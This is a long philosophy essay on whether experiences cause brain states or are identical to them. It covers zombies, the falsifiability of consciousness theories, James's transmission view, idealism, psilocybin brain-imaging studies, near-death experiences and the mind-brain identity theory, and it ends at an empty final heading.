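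### Zombies and the limits of reports

In philosophy, a zombie is a creature physically identical to a person but without any experiences. The woman's zombie twin would have N and would limp to the freezer for ice. If somebody asked, the twin would say that her ankle hurt terribly.

Chalmers uses zombies, physical duplicates of people that have no experiences, to argue for dualism. If a woman in pain could have such a duplicate, then the physical facts alone do not guarantee that she is in pain, so her pain must be something more. Physicalists reply that zombies may be imaginable without being possible, just as people could once imagine water that was not H2O. Either way, zombies illustrate a consequence of epiphenomenalism, which is that a change in the laws of nature could remove every experience in the world without affecting any conversation about experience.

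This is why researchers cannot test epiphenomenalism by asking people what they feel. When the volunteer presses her button, a signal from her brain moves her finger. If closure is true, that signal has a sufficient physical cause, so epiphenomenalists and identity theorists predict the same button presses. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, note that it is unclear how anyone could test for something that adds nothing to a theory's explanations or predictions.

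A related problem affects all theories of consciousness. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, describe how researchers usually test such theories. Let o be the data from one trial. From the brain recordings in o, the researchers work out which experiences the theory predicts, pred(o). From the person's report, they infer which experience she had, inf(o). The theory fails if

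inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

meaning that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

Suppose a theory predicts pain when, and only when, N occurs. Suppose also that engineers could build a system that gave all the volunteer's reports without ever being in N. Because the reports are the same, the researchers must infer the same pains in both cases. But the theory predicts pain only in the volunteer, so it must conflict with the inference in at least one case. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if brain data and reports can vary independently, such a substitution exists for every possible report, so either the theory is false or every inference from a report is wrong.

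A theory can avoid this by tying experience so closely to reports that the two can never disagree, but that makes it unfalsifiable. If "pain" means whatever makes people report pain, no substitution or other experiment could produce a mismatch.

In *No Substitute for Functionalism*, Ganesh (2020) replied with a proof that such substitutions are impossible for a broad class of functionalist theories, which define mental states by what they do. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that functionalist theories are still vulnerable, because researchers could replace a system with the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If the theory's prediction changes while the outputs stay the same, there is a mismatch. If no replacement changes the prediction, the theory depends only on the outputs and is trivial.

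The obvious response is to trust reports from healthy people but not from machines built to imitate them. Kleiner and Hoel object that the behaviour of an octopus or a monkey would then not count as evidence. Their objection seems hasty. A doctor can trust an ordinary thermometer without trusting one that somebody has rigged, and researchers can likewise give an animal's behaviour some weight without treating every possible source of the same behaviour alike.

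Consciousness differs from the thermometer example, in which scientists can measure the motion of a gas's molecules and, separately, take its temperature. In Kleiner and Hoel's setup, experiences can't be measured separately, because the physical system alone determines both the brain data and the reports. They suggest that one solution is a theory in which physics is not closed, so that experiences affect the data. An identity theorist would say that experiences already do, because they are part of the physical system. But to find out which part, researchers would still need to trust some reports.

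Kleiner and Hartmann go further and conclude that closure is unscientific and that researchers should abandon it. They reason that experimental results have to be stored physically, for example as a pattern of magnetized regions on a hard disk. If two theories of consciousness both leave physics as it is, they must predict the same pattern on the disk, so no experiment can decide between them.

Experiments can still show that a theory is wrong about the brain, as the Cogitate study did when it found no burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared. Kleiner and Hartmann allow for this. It is harder to decide which brain activity goes with experience. Suppose one area is active only when the volunteer reports pain, and another is active all the time. Someone could claim that activity in the second area goes with pain and that she has many pains she doesn't report. Researchers reject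 this because they assume her reports are roughly accurate. If closure is true, they cannot check that assumption against the pain itself.

That is a reason to state the assumption openly, but it is not evidence against closure, because whether ion channels obey ordinary physics does not depend on what is convenient for consciousness researchers.

### Would accurate reports be a coincidence?

In *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, Brownstein (2025) argues that if experiences had no effects, it would be extraordinary for people to talk about them. According to epiphenomenalism, people on a remote island who had all been zombies from birth could still come to describe how colours look and how sensations feel. Brownstein thinks this is extremely unlikely, because none of them would ever have had an experience to describe.

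The argument uses the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles always have exact positions and their starting positions determine what happens later. A history that ends with zombies discussing colour must therefore start from suitable positions. Brownstein compares this to pocketing every billiard ball with one shot. The cue ball's starting position and speed look ordinary, but only very precise values would work. Brownstein expects that the zombies' talk of experience would disappear if we ran their history backwards, moved the particles slightly at random and ran it forwards again. Brownstein concludes that experience must have guided the particles, and that physicists need to modify the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes.

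But giraffes would probably fail the same test. If we reran the history of life with small random changes, they might well not evolve, and nobody concludes that something non-physical guided their evolution. A result can depend on precise starting conditions without any later intervention. Brownstein needs a reason to think that talk of experience would be rare even among physical creatures with language and large brains, and the billiard shot doesn't provide one. An animal that keeps track of what it sees, and of how badly it is injured, might find words for these states useful whether or not it felt anything.

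A better argument from coincidence concerns the psychophysical laws, not the particles. Suppose ten brain states lead the volunteer to rate her pain from 1 to 10, and there are ten experiences of increasing intensity. The laws could pair the states with the experiences in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and only one puts the experiences in the order she reports. If experience has no effects, nothing in her behaviour could have favoured that pairing.

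The number exaggerates the coincidence, because we have no reason to think that all the pairings are equally likely. Scientists generally expect laws to be simple, and a law on which pain grows stronger as N does is simpler than almost any of the others. But a law on which pain grows *weaker* as N grows stronger would be just as simple. Simplicity therefore accounts for most of the coincidence, but it doesn't explain why the match is in the right direction, which was James's question.

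### Ukachoke's jug of hot water

In *The causal efficacy of consciousness*, the neurologist Chirapat Ukachoke (2026) describes what happens when a jug of hot water spills on someone's foot. Signals reach the spinal cord, and the foot jerks away. The skin reddens, the person gasps and looks down, and their heart speeds up. These reactions begin before the pain or alongside it, so the pain can't have started them. Later actions, such as examining the injury, might also occur without pain, since a robot could do something similar.

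Ukachoke thinks that remembering, comparing and reporting the pain are different because they concern what the pain feels like. The brain needs information about that feeling to do these things, and the information would not exist without the pain. The pain therefore affects the brain by supplying the information, although neurons do all the mechanical work.

The argument depends on what it means for the pain to supply information. If it means only that the information never occurs without the pain, epiphenomenalists can agree. They think that N causes the pain and also sends signals to the systems for memory and speech, so neither normally occurs without the other. In the same way, a fall in air pressure both lowers the barometer reading and brings the storm. But if it means that the information comes from the pain and not from N, then the premise already includes the claim that pain has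 effects, which the argument was supposed to establish.

Ukachoke considers the possibility that pain signals bypass the pain and go directly to the systems for memory, speech and so on. The objection is that each system would then need its own way of generating pain, and one might generate a burning pain while another generated a stabbing pain. But one neural state could send the same signal to every system and also cause a single pain, so epiphenomenalists don't need several generators.

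Another argument is that a pain without effects could not be the pain we know, because we would not be aware of it. On this view, awareness of a pain is a later event that the pain causes. An epiphenomenalist can reply that being in pain already means feeling it, and that only the later thoughts and reports are separate events.

Ukachoke also concedes that pain adds nothing to what the nervous system produces, and that this makes pain epiphenomenal on some definitions. Ukachoke still claims that certain outputs would not occur without pain. That can be true even if pain doesn't cause those outputs, because both could be effects of the same cause, as in the barometer example.

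### Do accurate reports need mental causes?

Perhaps both sides are wrong to focus on causation. A calendar app on a phone shows a meeting at three o'clock and sounds an alarm ten minutes before. We could explain the alarm entirely by the voltages in the phone's chips, without adding the meeting entry as an extra cause. But it is no coincidence that the alarm matches the entry. Someone who understood the chips and the software could work out from the voltages that there was an entry for three o'clock, and why the alarm would match it.

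This kind of connection, in which the physical facts fix the higher-level facts and we can understand why, is called intelligible supervenience. If mental states supervened on brain states in this way, we could explain why people's reports of their mental states are accurate without deciding whether mental states have effects of their own. The brain state that produced a report would also make it true, and we could understand how. The evolution of mental states would be easier to explain too, because selection for useful brain states would automatically select the mental states that go with them.

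The argument works well for memory. If remembering is storing information and retrieving it later, then a full description of the brain would show that someone remembers her address. The argument is less convincing for pain. Dualists are dualists precisely because they think no description of neurons, however complete, would show why N hurts. A functionalist can answer that pain is just a state with a certain role, such as detecting damage and making people protect the injury. Anyone who thinks this leaves out the feeling will say it still doesn't explain why N hurts.

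Still, the argument shows that the fact that pain has effects is not enough to explain why reports of pain are accurate. Suppose pain causes people to say "ouch", but only because of a law that could have been different. Under another law, a pleasant warmth would have made them say it, and they would have sounded just as sincere.

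## Could the mind cause brain states, or could both depend on something else?

Epiphenomenalists agree with most neuroscientists that the brain produces experience. People who deny this have variously proposed that mental states cause the brain states that accompany them, that experience comes from somewhere else and the brain only transmits or filters it, that brain activity is what experience looks like from outside, or that mind and brain both depend on something more basic. Popular accounts often confuse these views. One way to distinguish them is to ask what each implies about the effects of a stroke or of stimulating the brain with an electrode.

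### Reverse causation

In the simplest version of reverse causation, the woman's pain, M, causes the neural state N, and N has no effect on M. Destroying N should then leave the pain as it was, and switching N on should not hurt. The view that the brain produces experience predicts the opposite, and for sensations that prediction seems right. When Penfield stimulated his patient's visual cortex, the patient saw a star, and people with damage to certain visual areas say the world looks grey.

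A defender of reverse causation could reject these reports. If N leads to speech, damage to N might stop a man from saying that he sees red even though he still sees it, and an electrode might make him describe a star he never saw. But researchers used the same kind of report to find the correlation between M and N. If such reports can be completely wrong, we have little reason to believe in the correlation that reverse causation is meant to explain.

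Most interactionists think the mind causes brain states only when we make decisions. On their view, a woman whose motor cortex is damaged may decide to stand up and find that she can't. Someone who thinks the brain produces decisions will expect the same, as long as the neural basis of the decision lies in an undamaged area. Her case would distinguish between the two views only if she could still decide after losing every area on which decisions seem to depend, and had some way to tell us.

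Kriegel mentions a more extreme dualism, in which experience is completely independent of the brain. One version implies that experiences have no neural correlates, so the search for them will fail. This view can at least be tested, but it is hard to reconcile with the effects of anaesthetics.

### James's coloured glass

William James's *Human Immortality* (1898) is the best-known statement of the idea that the brain transmits experience. James was answering people who thought science had ruled out life after death. They argued that thought is a function of the brain, and that a function can't outlast its organ. James accepted the first claim for the sake of argument, including the evidence that seeing depends on the occipital lobes and hearing on part of the temporal lobes. But he pointed out that "function" can mean several things.

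James suggested that the brain might have a *transmissive* function with respect to experience. Coloured glass has this function because it lets through light from elsewhere and changes its colour, and the keys of an organ have it because they let air into one pipe or another. A kettle, by contrast, has a *productive* function because it makes steam, and the trigger of a crossbow has a *permissive* function because it removes the obstacle holding the string, so the bow springs back. If the brain transmits experience, its activity would lower a barrier and let through part of a larger consciousness in a limited form. When the brain died, that stream would vanish from the natural world, but its source would remain.

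This view makes the same predictions about injuries as the productive view, as James intended. Let b be the state of a person's brain, s the state of the source and e the person's experience. If the brain produces experience, then

e = P(b).

If it transmits experience, then

e = T(b, s).

Suppose the source always stays in the same state, s₀. Then T(b, s₀) depends only on b, and someone who believes in production can set P(b) = T(b, s₀). The two views then agree about every possible brain state, whether a stroke, an electrode or a glass of wine caused it.

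They could disagree if the source changed while the brain did not, as the light through a church window fades at dusk although the glass stays the same. Two identical brain states would then go with different experiences. But people use their brains to report their experiences, so identical brain states would produce identical reports. A change in the source would be detectable only if it also changed the brain. The transmission view therefore becomes testable when its supporters add that the source acts on the brain, but it then faces the same objections from physics as interactionism.

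### Why does one injury remove colours and another faces?

A barrier that only rises and falls could explain changes in the amount of experience, as in sleep and anaesthesia, but not the loss of one particular kind. Damage to one brain area can take away colour vision, while damage to another can leave someone unable to recognize faces. The filter must therefore have many channels, each letting through a particular kind of content. James's organ is a better model than his coloured glass, because a broken key silences one note without affecting the others.

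Supporters of the view often compare the brain to a radio, which can distort a broadcast without affecting the station. But brain damage can leave a person unable to recognize faces and otherwise largely unaffected. A faulty radio may hiss or lose the bass, but no fault in it removes a single ability from the newsreader. For the comparison to work, the broadcast would have to arrive already divided into colours, faces, words and memories, with a separate part of the radio for each.

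We would also need to know why the channels are where they are. The area whose loss removes colour vision receives signals from the eyes that carry information about wavelengths. If the brain produces experience, we would expect the area needed for colour vision to receive those signals. A supporter of transmission has to add that information about colour opens the channel for colour. James said something similar about hearing. When his voice strikes a listener's ears, he said, the listener's brain becomes "more pervious", and an awareness of what he is saying slips through.

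This addition is consistent, but it means that the brain's handling of information determines which colour a person sees, whose face she recognizes and what she remembers. The source accounts only for the fact that she experiences anything. That might still be important, since nobody can explain why neural activity should feel like anything. But this view offers less comfort to someone who hopes to survive death as the same person, because everything that made her that person seems to depend on the brain.

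James's critics raised this objection. In the preface to the second edition, he replied that each experience might leave a trace in the larger self, as writing a cheque leaves a stub in the chequebook, and that these traces could preserve a person's memories after death. The evidence about brains neither supports nor excludes this.

James also argued that production is no easier to understand than transmission. We can picture how a kettle turns water into steam, because water and steam both consist of moving molecules, but nobody can picture how a brain makes a feeling. He wrote that, strictly speaking, scientists have observed only that brain activity and consciousness vary together. He was right that this leaves both views open. However, the transmission view requires both a brain and a separate source of consciousness that nobody has detected. Whether that counts against its truth depends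 on how strongly simplicity counts as evidence for a theory.

James quoted the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, who thought that recovery from brain injury favours the transmission view. When a patient regains a lost ability because other parts of the brain take over, Schiller found it easiest to suppose that consciousness had built itself a new mechanism. But neurons change their connections with use, so we should expect some recovery on the productive view too. Schiller's explanation would have an advantage if patients regained abilities that their remaining tissue could not support.

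### Brain activity as the appearance of experience

Idealists who accept that brains exist think brains are made of experience. The philosopher Bernardo Kastrup calls his version analytic idealism. He thinks there is one universal consciousness and that each person is a dissociated part of it. Psychiatrists speak of dissociation when parts of someone's mind seem cut off from one another. On Kastrup's view, a surgeon looking at a patient's brain sees how the patient's experience appears to someone on the other side of such a division.

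In an interview with Beshara Magazine, *Christof Koch* (2026), Koch explains the idea with a comparison he traces to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Universal consciousness is like an ocean, and a person is like a whirlpool in it that lasts for some decades and then dissolves. The whirlpool's shape is the spinning water, so it doesn't cause the water to spin. A stick pushed into the whirlpool changes how the water moves. Similarly, an electrode, which is also the outward appearance of some process in the universal mind, can alter the process that appears as a brain.

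An idealist of this kind therefore expects injuries and electrodes to change experience in all the ways they do. An identity theorist expects the same, since both think brain activity and experience are one process. They disagree about which description is more basic.

People often confuse this view with James's. *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, 2026), for example, describes analytic idealism as treating the brain as a filter or shaper of experience. But a filter is separate from what passes through it, whereas analytic idealism holds that brain activity is what a person's experience looks like. If the brain is a filter, a less active brain might let through more experience. On the idealist view, richer experience ought to appear as richer brain activity. Idealists can avoid this consequence by saying that some brain activity is the appearance of the dissociation itself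 and fades as the dissociation weakens, but they then need a way to tell which activity that is.

### Koch's change of mind

Koch has spent decades looking for neural correlates, at first with Crick, and is now the best-known neuroscientist sympathetic to idealism. In September 2026, an interviewer for Beshara Magazine suggested that he was quite sympathetic to Kastrup's view, and he said yes. *What extreme experience can teach us about consciousness*, from his employer, the Allen Institute, describes a talk that March in which he used a mystical experience to challenge the assumption that physics and biology can fully explain consciousness.

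He told Beshara Magazine that under a psychedelic drug he lost his sense of self and of time, and only an intense bright light remained. A few years later, he felt himself become one with everything, which left him certain that only pure consciousness truly exists. He added that he could be deluding himself, as people can about anything. Öz also reports that he does not present the experience as scientific evidence.

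That caution seems right. Koch says that such experiences typically last less than an hour by the clock, although the people who have them feel no time passing. If a change in the brain can remove the sense of time while time goes on, it may also create a sense of having met ultimate reality when no such meeting occurred.

Koch's change of mind has not turned him against the search for neural correlates, which he still regards as neutral between these views.

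### A common source

Leibniz compared the mind and the body to two clocks that keep the same time. They might agree because one drives the other, or because somebody keeps adjusting them, but Leibniz thought their maker had built them so well that they would always agree.

Ordinary clocks that agree only because they were built to keep the same time stop agreeing when someone interferes with one of them. Likewise, a stroke that damages the brain should leave the mind unaffected, and the patient should still see colours. To avoid this conclusion, Leibniz has to say that God foresaw the stroke, and Penfield's electrodes too. Pre-established harmony then fits any result, but only because its supporters can add each one to God's plan after learning it.

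Baruch Spinoza thought there is only one substance, which we can understand either as thought or as something extended in space. On his view, a person's mind and body are the same thing understood in these two ways, so neither acts on the other. An injury to the brain is also an event in the mind, and nothing has to be arranged in advance to make the two correspond. In *The entropic brain today*, Carhart-Harris (2026) prefers a related modern view, dual-aspect monism, as a framework for research on psychedelic drugs. But he also says experience and physiology cause each other. If they are two aspects of one thing, this can be true only in the sense that an earlier state of that thing, with both its aspects, causes a later one.

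Russellian monism is named after Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of matter but not its inner nature. Russellian monists suggest that this inner nature is also the raw material of experience. If so, rearranging the matter in a brain rearranges that raw material too, and a stroke or an electrode should affect experience just as physicalists expect. Kriegel adds that if this inner nature is itself experience, the view becomes a form of idealism.

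The main difficulty for Russellian monists is explaining how tiny ingredients combine into one person's experience. Koch gives the example of a hand exerciser. Even if its particles had some extremely primitive consciousness, he argues, putting them together would not make the exerciser conscious.

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, proposes that the ingredients are united by a shared quantum state in microtubules, tiny tubes that help give cells their structure. Wiest's laboratory gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, and the rats took significantly longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. This suggests that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. A physicalist could accept that and conclude that microtubules belong to N, since the rats' behaviour provides no evidence about the inner nature of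 matter.

| View | An injury destroys N | An electrode switches N on | Does the prediction differ from production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse causation | M continues | M does not occur | Yes |
| Transmission | A channel closes and M stops | A channel opens and M occurs | Only if the source can change the brain |
| Idealism | M stops | M occurs | No |
| Pre-established harmony | M stops, as God planned | M occurs, as God planned | No |
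| Spinoza's view and Russellian monism | M stops | M occurs | No |

People who doubt that the brain produces experience have looked for unusual cases in which experience seems to increase while brain activity decreases, because ordinary brain injuries don't support their view.

### Psilocybin and the quiet brain

The best-known case comes from psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies* (Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues, 2012) reported brain scans of volunteers who had taken the drug. *The entropic brain*, a later review by the team, describes the design. Fifteen healthy people each received an injection of 2 milligrams of psilocybin, and a placebo on another occasion, during an 18-minute scan of blood flow in the brain. The drug takes effect within seconds when injected. Blood flow fell in several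 regions, including the thalamus and parts of the cortex that combine information from many sources, and it rose nowhere. Another 15 volunteers showed a similar pattern on a different kind of fMRI scan.

This surprised many neuroscientists, because the volunteers' experiences were unusually intense. *Restructuring consciousness* notes that earlier scans had suggested that psilocybin activates the cortex. Supporters of the filter view readily explained the result by arguing that a less active filter lets more through.

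The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because blood flow is only an indirect measure of what neurons do. Carhart-Harris now thinks that the drug may have narrowed the blood vessels at first, and he describes its main effect as "excitatory dysregulation" rather than a drop in activity. A study of mice supports this concern. In *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons and capillaries at the same time. After psilocybin, the extra blood flow that follows a visual stimulus lasted longer, although the neurons responded as before. In people, *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow* found that relative blood flow rose in some regions, such as the hippocampus, and fell in others.

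In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (2024), Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues studied how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. They enrolled seven healthy adults who had taken a psychedelic before and scanned each about 18 times over several weeks. One participant could not tolerate the scanner on psilocybin, which left six for the main analysis. On different days, the participants took 25 milligrams of psilocybin and 40 milligrams of methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that raised their heart rates by a similar amount. Four returned months later for another dose of psilocybin.

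Psilocybin changed participants' brain connectivity 3.52 times as much as it normally changes from one day to the next, compared with 1.10 times for methylphenidate. The change under psilocybin was about as large as the difference between one person's brain and another's. Regions that are usually synchronized became less so, and networks that are usually distinct became harder to tell apart. The effect shrank when participants had to match pictures with spoken words.

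Larger changes in connectivity also accompanied more intense experiences. Participants filled in a questionnaire about feelings such as awe, unity and the loss of time and space, and the change in connectivity accounted for 81% of the variation in their scores. This figure covers all 16 drug sessions, including the six with methylphenidate, so some of the correlation probably reflects the difference between psilocybin, which strongly affects both the brain and experience, and methylphenidate, which does not. One participant vomited half an hour after taking psilocybin, and the scans from that day looked much like scans without the drug.

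Lost synchrony helps explain how a brain could look quieter without doing less. A microphone hung above a football stadium records a strong, regular signal when the whole crowd chants together. When everyone turns to talk to their neighbours, the signal becomes weaker and more irregular, although people are speaking just as much and saying more. Siegel and colleagues suggest that desynchronization may explain why psychedelics weaken the brain's local fluctuations while raising its energy use.

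The reverse happens in an epileptic seizure. Carhart-Harris lists seizures, along with deep sleep and anaesthesia, among states in which brain activity becomes more predictable and consciousness shrinks or disappears. The amount of activity is therefore a poor guide to the amount of experience. According to integrated information theory, even inactive neurons can contribute to experience, just as we can learn something from a smoke alarm's silence if the alarm works.

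The 2012 result appealed to supporters of transmission because the filter seemed to be doing less. They can also say that desynchronized networks are a sign of an open filter. But if a quiet brain and a disorderly one both count as open filters, it is hard to know what a closed one would look like before asking people what they experienced.

The support would be much stronger if direct recordings of neurons showed activity throughout the brain falling almost to nothing while experience grew richer. Researchers would also need to establish when the experience happened, for example by playing random words that the participant could later repeat. Otherwise, the experience might have occurred before the activity fell or after it returned.

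### Near-death experiences

The problem of timing is even harder in cardiac arrest. When someone's heart stops, blood stops reaching the brain, and the person collapses within seconds. Yet some survivors remember vivid experiences, such as reviewing their lives or watching doctors from above. If these experiences occurred while the brain was inactive, the brain could not have produced them.

The AWARE-II study, published in 2023, followed 567 patients whose hearts stopped, of whom 53 survived. According to *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025), 39% of survivors reported a sense of having been aware without remembering specific events, and 21% had what researchers call a recalled experience of death. Another 2%, or about one person, recalled seeing and hearing things. An earlier study, AWARE, covered 2,060 cardiac arrests with 140 survivors.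 In that study, 9% had experiences of this kind and 2% described events they had seen and heard.

These figures show that people sincerely remember the experiences, but not that the brain was inactive at the time. Doctors were pressing on the patients' chests, which sends some blood to the brain. *Lapses of the Heart* explains that soon after an arrest some areas of the brain may receive no blood while others receive a little or even more than usual, so groups of neurons may briefly become active. Even *Quantum evidence of nonlocal consciousness during clinical death*, which argues that consciousness extends beyond the brain, reports that organized electrical activity returned in some AWARE-II patients during resuscitation, sometimes 30 to 60 minutes after the heart had stopped.

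A patient's failure to respond doesn't prove unconsciousness either. According to the Allen Institute, nearly a quarter of intensive-care patients who can't move or speak are aware. Someone in cardiac arrest might hear a doctor's voice and later remember it as part of a scene, or the whole experience might occur as the brain recovers.

Ross and colleagues tried to study consciousness under more controlled conditions. In some operations on the heart and lungs, surgeons cool the patient, usually to below 20°C, and stop the circulation. The researchers recruited 36 such patients. While the circulation was stopped, a tablet showed one of ten pictures, and headphones repeated the words "apple, pear, banana" every five minutes. The equipment worked in 29 operations.

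The researchers later interviewed 35 of the patients, and none remembered the picture or the words. When asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients gave the right ones. Ross and colleagues consider this a possible sign of unconscious learning, but all three fruits are common answers. If people chose at random from the six most familiar fruits, there would be 20 possible sets of three, and each patient would have a 5% chance of naming the right set. In a group of 35, three or more would succeed by luck about one time in four. To interpret the result, researchers need to know how often people answer "apple, pear, banana" without having been played anything.

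Three patients had other memories. One recalled a conversation with God, and another remembered annoying voices and a nurse who tried to take blood after the operation. None of the three had usable recordings of brain activity. Of the nine patients who did, three showed slow waves while their circulation was stopped, and the other six showed no clear brain activity. Researchers therefore can't match any experience in the study to a period without clear brain activity.

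Experiments with hidden pictures could in principle test whether cardiac arrest survivors saw something their eyes could not have seen. A computer would choose one of ten pictures at random every minute, and nobody in the room would know which was showing. The picture would face the ceiling, so that only someone looking down could see it. If one survivor named the picture correctly, luck would be a plausible explanation. The probability of five survivors in a row doing so by luck would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. No study of this kind has yet reported a clear success.

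The researchers would also have to record an inactive brain during that minute, ideally with electrodes inside the skull, because electrodes on the scalp can miss activity deep in the brain. Such a result would be very strong evidence against the view that the brain produces experience. It would not show which alternative is true, because either a soul that had left the body or James's larger consciousness could see the picture. It would even be hard to explain for an idealist who thinks that every human experience appears from outside as brain activity.

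The patients would also have to remember the picture and talk about it. If the brain was inactive when they saw it, something must later have changed the brain to match what they saw. That would be an effect of the mind on the brain that current physics doesn't allow for.

### Lucid episodes before death

Families and nurses sometimes report that a person with severe dementia, who has not recognized anyone for months, suddenly speaks clearly and remembers the past, then dies within hours or days. People call this terminal lucidity. According to Neuroscience News, Koch was to describe it in a talk at an April 2026 symposium as one of the experiences that still lack a strictly scientific explanation.

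Supporters of the filter view argue that dementia destroys brain tissue, so if the brain produced a person's memories, they should not return shortly before death. If the brain is a filter, its final breakdown might let the memories through. But supporters then have to explain why earlier damage had the opposite effect, taking away memories, names and faces for years. If that damage stopped memories from passing through the filter, further damage should stop more of them.

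Someone who thinks the brain produces memories can say that the disease had blocked some of them without destroying them. A person who can't recall a word in the morning may recall it in the afternoon, which shows that whatever stored the word was still there. Perhaps stress hormones, a change in medication or some other event near death briefly helps the surviving networks work together. Nobody has established this, but researchers could test it.

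Researchers would first need to know whether lucid episodes are really more common before death. Suppose that each of 1,000 patients has one lucid hour at a random time in the last year of life. About 19 will have it in the final week (1,000 × 7/365), and their families will probably never forget it. Families are less likely to talk about a lucid hour that came six months earlier. To avoid this bias, nurses would have to record every episode from an early stage of the illness, whether or not the patient died soon afterwards.

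Brain recordings during an episode would help show which areas had become active again. Activity in speech areas would not count against the filter view, because on any view a person needs those areas to talk. The telling case would be a patient who recovered a detailed memory, which relatives could check, after losing the tissue that had stored it. Researchers currently can't identify the tissue that stores a particular memory in a living person, so they could not recognize such a case.

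## Are mental states simply brain states?

According to the identity theory, the woman's pain, M, is the neural state N, just as Clark Kent is Superman. Since they are one thing, nobody needs to explain how either brings about the other. Anyone who says that the brain produces experience, or transmits it from elsewhere, is describing two things and has to explain how they are connected.

### One state with two names

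The psychologist U. T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), put the theory forward as a scientific hypothesis, like the hypothesis that lightning is a motion of electric charges. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote its best-known defence, *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), and insisted that he meant "is" strictly. On his view, a sensation is the brain process itself, not an earlier stage of it or something that happens alongside it. This differs from the sense in which a successful general "is" the small boy who once stole some apples, since the boy is an earlier stage of the general's life.

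A causal chain such as

C-fibre firing → N → activity in the motor cortex → wince

therefore has no separate place for the pain. "N" and "the pain" name the same link, so no arrow runs from one to the other, and the pain has all of N's causes and effects.

Some objections to the identity theory are easy to answer. One is that people can describe their aches without knowing anything about the brain, which Aristotle thought was an organ for cooling the body. But people can also talk about lightning, which is an electrical discharge, without knowing anything about electricity. Another objection is that someone who has looked at a bright lamp may see a yellowish-orange after-image on the wall, yet a surgeon would find nothing orange in her brain. Place thought this objection wrongly treats her description as a report on an orange object inside her, which he called the phenomenological fallacy.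 In his view, she is saying that her experience is like the one she has when she looks at something orange. Smart adds that the theory identifies the experience, not the after-image, with a brain state, and an experience of orange doesn't have to be orange.

Polák and Marvan argue that materialists have to give up the idea that N causes the pain, although many neuroscientists combine materialism with this idea. If N causes the pain, the two are distinct. But materialists believe that every experience is realized by some brain state, so another brain state, N′, must realize the pain. N is then only an earlier cause, like the firing of the C-fibres, and N′ is the true correlate. If we say that N′ causes the pain too, the same reasoning leads to a third state, and so on.

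The argument works only if a brain state can't cause the experience it realizes, which Searle may deny. Materialists can still say that N makes up the pain without being identical to it. Dualists can ignore the argument, since they don't believe any brain state realizes the pain.

### From correlation to identity

Place saw that a correlation doesn't establish an identity. The tides vary with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks a record of the tides is a record of the moon's phases. He suggested that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account of that event directly explains what ordinary people observe. Moving charges produce the light that makes people report lightning, so the lightning is the moving charges. The moon affects measurements of the tides only indirectly, by moving the sea. By this test, the woman's pain is N if N directly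 explains why she reports a pain.

An epiphenomenalist can agree that N explains her report, and add that N also causes a pain that plays no part in producing the report. Passing Place's test therefore doesn't rule out epiphenomenalism.

Later identity theorists have relied on inference to the best explanation. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, sets out an argument that Christopher Hill, Brian McLaughlin and others have defended:

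1. Each kind of experience occurs when, and only when, a certain kind of physical state does, and this is no accident.
2. If each kind of experience is the physical state that it goes with, that would explain why.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. Therefore, each kind of experience is a kind of physical state.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker put more weight on what scientists can explain once they accept an identity. Physicists can show that H2O molecules form a lattice when they slow down. This explains why cooling water makes it freeze, but only if water is H2O, temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion and freezing is the formation of the lattice. Similarly, suppose neuroscientists can show how N activates the motor cortex. If the woman's pain is N, they have also explained why pain makes her wince.

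In *Mind-brain identity and evidential insulation*, Hohwy (2011) describes how confidence in an identity could grow step by step. Researchers first gather evidence that water and H2O occur together, then compare explanations for this. Neither comes before the other, so one probably doesn't cause the other. Changing the bonds between the molecules always changes the water, so the two probably aren't separate effects of a common cause. The bonds also explain why water expands when it freezes. Identity fits all these findings, and Hohwy thinks neuroscientists can reason in the same way about brain states and experiences.

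Some of these steps work better for water than for pain. Brain stimulation counts against a common cause, but nobody can establish that N and the pain begin at exactly the same moment. Hohwy also cites the effects of mental states as evidence against epiphenomenalism, but no experiment has separated those effects from the effects of brain states. The main remaining objection to a basic law by which N causes pain is that it would fit badly with the rest of science. That objection appeals to simplicity, and the correlation does not support it.

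### Firm but not unshakeable

Hohwy also explains how the evidence for an identity could be strong and still be open to challenge. He imagines two kinds of particle called snarks and boojums, names taken from Lewis Carroll. Physicists can detect snarks in many ways, but they can detect boojums only by a vapour trail. The two always turn up together, so physicists conclude that they are the same particles. Then somebody asks whether a trail might sometimes appear without a boojum. The physicists can't use the trails to check this, so they should become less confident in their conclusion. If they discovered another way to detect boojums, they could become more confident again.

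Hohwy calls this evidential insulation. The fewer ways there are to detect something, the more insulated it is. For a researcher who studies other people, pain is like a boojum, because the evidence for it comes from what they say and do. Hohwy imagines a scientist called Baker who has spent his life in a room without feeling pain. Baker has read all the brain scans and reports, and has concluded that pain is a brain state. But he can't rule out that the reports are "vacant", with no experience behind them. When he leaves the room and stubs his toe, he gains a second way to detect pain. He finds that his own reports of pain are accurate, and infers that those of people with similar bodies probably are too. He can then go back to believing that pain is a brain state, a belief Hohwy calls "firm but not unshakeable".

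This is a good account of how Baker could overcome his doubts about the correlation. Stubbing his toe gives him reason to think that pain accompanies N. It is less clear that the experience supports identity in particular, because a dualist who believes in a strict law linking N to pain would also expect pain to accompany N.

### Can an identity explain a correlation?

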